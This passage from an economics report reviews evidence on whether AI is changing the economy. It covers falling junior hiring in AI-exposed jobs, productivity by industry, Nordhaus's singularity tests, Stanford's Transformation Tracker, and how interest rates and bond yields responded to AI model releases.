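The economists' own checks also weaken the case. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of it opened before AI was widely used. It is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring, as the 16% figure did, have become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation. In a February 2026 update, they found that, with the fullest set of controls, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024 and that earlier falls probably had other causes. They describe the results as a pattern, not as proof that AI caused it.

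Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger looked for the cause by comparing American firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. Junior employment fell sharply at the adopters relative to the others, while senior employment hardly changed. The decline came more from slower hiring than from layoffs. The adopters may have differed in other ways, though. For example, a company under pressure to cut costs might both buy AI and stop recruiting graduates.

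In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers in exposed jobs, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that AI is responsible, because hiring should change most at firms that push AI. However, encouragement is an imperfect measure, since staff may use AI without it and a firm may hire fewer juniors because it expects AI to improve.

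Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work could also explain the fall in junior hiring in jobs exposed to AI, perhaps because beginners are harder to train at a distance. The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because many jobs that AI can do can also be done from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after controlling for remote work, so the disagreement is partly about measurement.

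Studies of the whole workforce mostly find little effect from AI on employment. The Budget Lab at Yale found almost no relationship between AI exposure and total employment, and two other economists found that exposed sectors had gained jobs up to 2024. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 had not risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees, even counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

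That result is consistent with the payroll figures, because the unemployment rate measures only whether people find work. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer but took a job in a shop counts as employed, and the missing programming job shows up only in data that track employment by occupation, as the payroll figures do.

The choice of industry can also hide an effect. Leland Crane and Paul Soto, who compiled the evidence on programmers' employment for the Federal Reserve, found that programming jobs are concentrated in professional and technical services as well as the information sector. A researcher who tracked only layoffs at software and media companies would miss many of these jobs.

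The decline in employment among young workers in AI-exposed jobs is well documented, but it is unclear how much of it AI caused. ChatGPT became available throughout the United States at once, so economists cannot compare places with and without it, as they compared counties near and far from hydropower to study electrification.

### Productivity by industry

If AI is making firms more productive, the gains should appear first in the industries that use it most. Soto and colleagues compared output per hour in three groups of industries, sorted by exposure to AI. The high-exposure group contains information, finance, and professional and business services, and the low-exposure group includes construction, utilities, hotels and transport. Productivity had already been growing faster in the high-exposure industries for years. A widening gap would be evidence of an AI effect, but they found that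 the trends had been fairly steady.

Syverson, who earlier calculated how much output the statistics would have to be missing to explain the post-2004 slowdown, made a similar comparison for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank. For each sector he calculated its contribution to national productivity growth:

contribution = sector's productivity growth × sector's share of hours worked

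One study subtracted each sector's contribution to productivity growth in 2007–19 from its contribution in 2019–25 and compared the change with the share of the sector's workers at firms that used AI. For example, if productivity growth rose by one percentage point in a sector with a tenth of all hours worked, that sector's contribution would rise by 0.1 points.

Productivity tended to improve more in sectors that used AI more, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. Retail was the main exception, with a strong acceleration in productivity although few retailers used AI. Without retail, the relationship is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be due to chance, but Syverson warns that there is no good reason to leave retail out. Half of the later period came before ChatGPT, so some of the improvement in high-use sectors must have had other causes.

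### Why gains on tasks shrink inside a firm

Experiments with software developers and other workers consistently find that AI makes people faster at particular tasks. The gain for their employer is usually much smaller. Suppose an insurer's staff spend 10% of their time writing letters, and AI halves the time a letter takes. That saves 5% of their hours. If only half of them use it, the insurer saves 2.5%, and less still if they spend some of the saved time checking the AI's drafts.

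An executive who uses AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week and works twice as fast in that time gets less than 4% more done over the week, so it is not surprising that few executives see an effect on sales per employee.

The saved time then has to go into something useful. Writing letters faster does not settle the insurer's claims sooner if they still wait for an assessor to visit the damaged house. Similarly, software developers who wrote far more code with AI released only somewhat more software, because other steps still limited releases. Firms that remove such bottlenecks have to spend money and time on retraining and new procedures, which lowers measured productivity at first, as the J-curve predicts.

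AI may raise productivity growth only temporarily. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Martin Baily, David Byrne, Aidan Kane and Paul Soto, 2025) distinguishes technologies like the light bulb from technologies like the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised output by letting people work after dark, but it stopped adding to growth once everyone had electric light. Similarly, suppose AI makes the firms that use it 10% more productive, and the share of firms using it rises from zero to half in five years. Productivity would grow about 1 percentage point a year faster for those five years, and then the extra growth would stop unless more firms adopted AI.

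The dynamo kept improving and led to other inventions, such as the single-storey factory, while the microscope made research more productive. Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI has features of both. That is encouraging about its long-run potential but gives little indication of when gains will appear, and the dynamo's gains took decades to reach the national figures.

### Space and stock that firms might no longer need

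On-board computers let hauliers carry the same freight with fewer trucks. AI could similarly reduce the equipment and stock that firms need. A call centre that handles half its calls automatically needs fewer desks, and a wholesaler with better sales forecasts can hold less stock. In the earlier brake pad example, a database reduced the spare stock to 33. Forecasts that cut the unpredictable part of weekly sales by a quarter would reduce it further, to 25.

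Savings like these would be an important sign of AI's effect, but the usual indicators would miss them. Soto and colleagues track data centres, chips, adoption, jobs and output per hour, but not call-centre seats, office floor space or inventories. Payroll figures for customer service are not a substitute, because they show fewer young representatives but more older ones, so the number of desks may not have fallen.

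Office construction is also a poor guide to AI's effects. US spending on building ordinary offices has fallen since 2020, but the shift to working from home that year would probably have caused a fall even without AI. A better test would be whether, among firms in the same industry and city, those that moved customer calls or forecasting to AI later gave up more space or held less inventory per dollar of sales than those that did not.

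## Economy-wide signs of transformative AI: growth, capital's share and interest rates

If AI began to replace labour throughout the economy, the change would eventually be obvious in national statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus worked out which statistics would change and in which direction. He defined a singularity as a point after which improvements in computing cascade through the economy and growth rises rapidly. He applied his tests to American data and concluded that the singularity was not near.

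### What would make growth take off

Cheap computing does not speed up growth by itself, because people also need food, buildings and energy. An earlier version of the article, Nordhaus (2015), argues that the outcome depends on how easily information capital, such as computers and software, can replace other inputs, mainly labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms increase capital relative to labour when capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. It determines how income divides between owners and workers:

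growth of (capital's share ÷ labour's share) = (elasticity − 1) × yearly fall in capital's relative price

Suppose capital receives 40% of income, labour receives 60%, and capital gets 10% cheaper relative to labour each year. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 1.25, the ratio of capital's share to labour's grows by 2.5% a year, and capital's share reaches 46% after ten years and 80% after about 70. If the elasticity is 0.8, capital's share falls to 35% in ten years. Machines eventually account for very little of income, and the supply of labour limits growth. If the elasticity stays above 1, machines end up doing nearly all the work, including making more machines, so growth keeps accelerating.

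Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant labour force, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improved by 10% a year. Growth became explosive after about 70 years, passing 20% a year at around the time capital's share passed 80%. Wages were rising by 200% a year in year 80, because output was enormous even though workers received a tiny share of it. A singularity therefore need not come with falling wages.

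| Nordhaus's test | Result in his drafts | Use in Stanford's Transformation Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous | Dropped |
| Faster productivity growth | Negative | Kept |
| Rising capital share | Positive | Kept |
| Rising, even accelerating, ratio of capital to output | Negative | Dropped |
| Rising share of information capital | Positive | Kept |
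| Productivity growth that the accounts miss | Negative | Dropped for now |

The two positive results were weak. Capital's share had risen by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, and at that rate it would not reach 80% until about 2100. Information capital would take more than a century to dominate. Software and research had grown from 1.5% of private fixed assets in 1960 to 5.2% in 2012, but the share of information-processing equipment had fallen from 4.5% to 3.7% since 1990.

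Extending a linear trend is a poor way to estimate the date of a singularity, because growth would accelerate as it approached. In the example above, capital's share initially rises about 0.6 percentage points a year, close to the rate Nordhaus observed. The early decades of a singularity could therefore look much like a slow drift with some other cause.

### The Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now keeps an updated set of such tests, the Transformation Tracker, which it launched in June 2026 as the Takeoff Tracker (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). The Lab dropped the elasticity of substitution because timely and consistent estimates are hard to produce. Nordhaus had found it close to 1, the value at which the prediction changes direction. The Lab also left out unmeasured productivity growth because nobody publishes regular estimates, but it hopes to add estimates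 from its GDP-B work on free services.

It dropped the ratio of capital to output as an indicator because the ratio could move either way. Firms may pile up computers before automation raises output much, which would increase the ratio. Later it should fall, because fast growth requires each dollar of capital to produce a lot. In an economy where machines do all the work, growth before depreciation is roughly the share of output invested multiplied by output per dollar of capital. If people invest half of output, growth is about 17% a year when $1 of output takes $3 of capital, and 50% when it takes $1.

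The Lab added measures of interest rates, energy and supply chains, making twelve indicators in all. These were the readings on 1 July 2026:

| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business fixed assets |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
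| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity, TFP and energy consumption; network-adjusted capital share in electronics, and the highest in any industry |
| Contradictory | None |

The Lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation. To classify each indicator, it fits a straight-line trend, typically to data from 1997 to 2019, and measures how far and for how long the indicator usually strays from that trend. It then simulates many possible paths for the years after 2019 and compares them with the average of the latest year's data. An average at or above the 95th percentile of the simulated paths counts as strong evidence, one between the 80th and 95th as mild, and one at or below the 20th as contradictory. Using a year's average limits the effect of a single good quarter.

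Six of the twelve indicators landed in the mild or strong categories, compared with about 2.4 expected by chance if nothing had changed. But several of the indicators move together, and the Lab centres its simulated paths on the trend's value in 2010 instead of extending the trend to the present, which makes high readings more likely for some indicators.

Suppose a share was 30% in 1997 and has risen by 0.2 percentage points every year since. Its trend value is 32.6% in 2010 and 35.8% in 2026. If 95% of the simulated paths lie below 34.6%, the 2026 figure counts as strong evidence, even though the share has kept rising at the same rate as before chatbots. If the Lab had extended the trend to 2026, the same figure would fall in the middle of the simulated paths and count as neutral.

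The Lab did this deliberately, because it treats the persistence of a trend as evidence. This is reasonable for judging whether the economy is moving towards one that runs on capital, but it cannot show whether AI has changed the trend's direction or speed. Both "strong" series continued a rise that began well before modern AI. Economists have blamed the earlier rise in capital's share on globalization, the market power of large firms, weaker unions and other causes, whose estimated effects add up to many times the actual rise. Nordhaus also warned that part of the rise might reflect housing or measurement errors.

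The mild reading for information-processing equipment is also weaker evidence than it appears. The equipment's share has only returned to its early-2000s level, so the indicator would also have risen during the dot-com boom, and no singularity followed. The Lab values equipment at current prices, so the recent rise in computer prices increases the share even if firms install nothing new.

Software's share of assets could fall, rather than rise, because AI was working well. Statisticians value in-house programs at cost, so a program that AI helped to write in half the time would have about half the recorded value. Firms might offset this by writing many more programs.

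### Machines that make machines

The network-adjusted capital share is probably the most informative indicator of automation, though it is the least familiar. It is the fraction of the money spent on a product that goes to owners of capital, including those at every supplier in the production chain.

Suppose a robot costs $100. Its maker pays $25 in wages, keeps $25 for the owners of its factory and spends $50 on parts. The parts maker pays $20 in wages and keeps $30 for its owners. Capital receives $25 + $30 = $55 of the $100, so its network-adjusted share is 55%. If robots replace everyone in the robot factory and the price stays the same, the share rises to 80%. Robots still cannot multiply freely, because the parts for each robot still take $20 of labour. At 100%, machines could make more machines with no workers anywhere in the supply chain.

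Data from one company would leave out the labour its suppliers use. If a robot maker handed its assembly work to a contractor, its own wage bill would disappear, but the network-adjusted share would not change as long as the contractor used the same labour.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses American input-output tables to estimate how quickly machinery could reproduce itself if all labour were automated. It calculates that the economy could double in about a year with no other improvement in technology.

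The Tracker shows no sign of this process. The network-adjusted share in electronics is flat or slightly falling, and the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century. A rise could also have causes other than new automation. If a chip designer with the same staff doubled its prices because chips were scarce, the extra profit would count as capital income and raise the share.

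### Energy

By July 2026, growth in electricity generation was slightly above its historical average, but growth in total energy consumption was not. Rising demand from data centres would produce this pattern if the rest of the economy were growing normally, but so would other new uses of electricity.

Total energy use is a better sign of transformation than electricity use alone, because an economy producing far more goods would also use more fuel in mines, factories and transport. But it would react slowly. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* calls energy production probably the best single proxy for the size of the economy. It calculates that energy production could not double in the first two years after full automation, even if people held their consumption steady and reinvested everything else, because today's economy makes too little of the equipment needed.

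The amount of useful computing can grow much faster than its energy use. Nordhaus estimated that the power needed for a given amount of calculation had fallen about ten-trillion-fold since the ENIAC, one of the earliest computers. Flat energy use would therefore be weak evidence against a transformation confined to office work, but stronger evidence against one in which machines were building factories.

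### Why expecting rapid growth should raise interest rates

All these statistics describe what has already happened, whereas interest rates on long-term bonds depend on what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected transformative AI, real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would be far higher. They start from a standard formula:

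r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and ρ is impatience, the extra return people want just for waiting. The term θ measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If θ is 1, a person who is 10% richer values an extra dollar about 10% less.

Suppose someone expects to consume 10% more next year, with θ = 1 and ρ = 1%. A dollar next year is worth 1/1.1 of a dollar today to them, and impatience reduces this by another 1%, to about 90 cents. They will lend a dollar only if they get back about $1.11, an interest rate of 11%, which matches 1% + 1 × 10%. With growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. Chow and colleagues define successful transformative AI as growth above 30% a year, which implies a rate above 31%, far higher than any advanced economy has had.

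Economists usually estimate θ at between 0.5 and 5, so growth of 10% could mean an interest rate anywhere from 6% to 51%. All of these values imply a large increase in the rate.

Expecting a catastrophe would also raise interest rates, because people who think AI might kill everyone have less reason to save. A 5% yearly risk of extinction adds about five percentage points to the time-discount rate ρ. High rates therefore could not show whether investors expected rapid growth or catastrophe, though either would mean that they took AI seriously.

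Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made this argument in a 2023 blog post, where they noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. Either transformative AI was unlikely in that period, or markets were badly wrong.

Their evidence that expected growth raises real interest rates comes mainly from bonds whose payments rise with inflation. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. But the American data go back only to 1999, so they cover barely two separate decades, and none of the four countries grew by 10% a year or more in the period studied. The bond data are therefore much better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size at such growth rates. Survey forecasts from 89 countries also link faster expected growth to higher real rates.

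Low rates also cannot rule out a modest chance of transformation. Suppose investors think there is a 90% chance that growth stays at 2% for 30 years and a 10% chance that it jumps to 10% after ten years. With the same ρ and θ, the 30-year rate would be 3% if they were certain that growth would stay at 2%, and 8.3% if they were certain of the jump. A bond's price is the average of what its payment is worth in each scenario, weighted by probability. The payment is worth far more if growth stays at 2%, so that scenario dominates the average and the rate is 3.3%. Even if investors thought the two scenarios equally likely, the rate would be only 4.7%. Other influences on bonds could easily hide the 0.3-point increase caused by a 10% chance of the jump.

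### When the formula fails

Uncertainty about growth can cancel out the effect. A fuller version of the formula subtracts ½ × θ² × the variance of growth, because people save more when they fear bad outcomes. With θ = 2, raising the standard deviation of growth from 2% to 10% lowers the interest rate by about 1.9 points.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is not really one thing. Chow and colleagues themselves give two cases in which growth would not raise rates. If AI keeps producing new goods that people badly want, such as cures for diseases, an extra dollar might stay as valuable as before. People who care only about how they compare with their neighbours gain nothing when everyone gets richer at once. A risk of extinction would still affect rates in both cases.

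The formula also treats the whole country as one person. If AI takes over most work, the gains may go mainly to shareholders, while workers who fear losing their wages buy safe bonds and push rates down. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). An earlier model by Maresca (2025) gave the opposite result, because households want to accumulate wealth before AI arrives, and their expectations alone could push interest rates up well in advance. The predicted effect on rates thus depends on whom economists expect AI to enrich and how they expect people to prepare for it.

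More government borrowing can also raise interest rates, because people may need a higher return to hold the extra bonds. The Tracker's mild reading for real interest rates might therefore have little to do with AI.

In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations. Investors may have been wrong, and anyone who believes that would have no reason to treat low rates as evidence about AI itself.

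Share prices are even harder to interpret. Faster growth raises future profits, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. If profits grow as fast as consumption, a share is worth about 1/(r − g) times its yearly payout. With ρ = 1% and θ = 1, that is 100 times the payout at any growth rate, so news of faster growth leaves the price unchanged. With θ = 2, raising growth from 2% to 10% cuts the price from 33 times the payout to 9 times. A high share price can suggest that a firm has valuable software and skills that its accounts leave out, but high prices across the whole market are weak evidence about expected growth.

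### Bond yields when new AI models come out

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked for changes in investors' beliefs by tracking US government bond yields (the returns investors earn on the bonds) around the release of new AI models. Their first version covered releases in 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

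Yields fell, although the simple formula predicts that news of faster growth will raise them. The average fall exceeded 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and lasted about six weeks. To check whether this was luck, the economists shuffled the release dates within each year and measured how often the random dates gave falls as large. They also compared releases with central bank meetings, government bond auctions and big technology conferences, and confirmed that no group of three or fewer releases accounted for the pattern.

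They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. They counted a release as good news about AI progress if the forecast date for general AI moved earlier around that time. Yields fell mainly around these releases. Changes in yields around the other releases were smaller and not statistically significant.

This sorting is the best evidence that the falls were related to AI. The timing is less convincing because the windows overlap heavily. The 30 six-week windows total 180 weeks, and the whole period lasted only about 160. Andrews and Farboodi adjust for the overlap, but few weeks outside the windows were left for comparison.

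The paper's simplest model, with θ = 2, implies that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 percentage points. If these changes were permanent, 30 releases would have cut expected growth by about 1.5 percentage points, leaving very little of ordinary American growth. It is much more likely that the effect faded or that something else pushed yields down.

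Andrews and Farboodi discuss several possible explanations. AI may shift wealth towards rich households, which save more and buy safe assets. Or good news about AI may make investors more confident that the government can pay its debts, because a richer country pays more tax. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung and Paron use the second explanation to question whether markets took the releases as bad news for growth.

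The economist Daniel Björkegren repeated the exercise in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) for models that anyone can download. Yields rose around those releases but fell around releases of closed models, which can't be downloaded. One possible explanation is that investors expect the gains from downloadable models to spread more widely.

Bond investors seem to respond to AI news, but their response does not show what they expect to happen. It also undermines the Tracker's use of interest rates. The Lab counts a rise in rates as a sign of transformation, but good news about AI has recently lowered them. The Lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because its direction was ambiguous, and the direction of interest rates is ambiguous too.

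### Which signs would come early and which late

Asset prices could move years before AI had any effect on production, since investors trade on expectations. Spending on information equipment would rise next, because firms buy computers before they learn to use them. That spending also reflects expectations, as it does with today's data centres.

Electricity use and capital's share would move at about the same time as automation, although capital's share might dip first. In the earlier J-curve example, a firm pays its workers $65 million of its $100 million output, then loses $3.25 million of output while they reorganize. Capital's recorded share falls from 35% to 32.8% that year and rises to 35.6% the next. If thousands of firms reorganized around AI at once, the Tracker could show evidence against transformation just as the transformation was beginning.

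Growth in GDP and TFP would probably be the last sign to appear. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Lab, warned against relying on lagging indicators when it launched its AI indicators. But the Tracker is designed to focus on direct measures of economic impact, so it is better at confirming a transformation than at giving early warning.

The delay could be long even if AI can do most work. Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which tasks depend on one another, so the slowest ones hold back the rest. In their model, automation speeds up growth, but very gradually. Suppose every product requires ten tasks that take equal time, and over 20 years AI takes over five of them at almost no cost. Workers then spend all their time on the other five, so output per hour doubles. That is growth of about 3.5% a year, compared with 2.9% in the United States from 1948 to 1973. For the first several years,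 economists would struggle to distinguish it from an ordinary period of strong growth.
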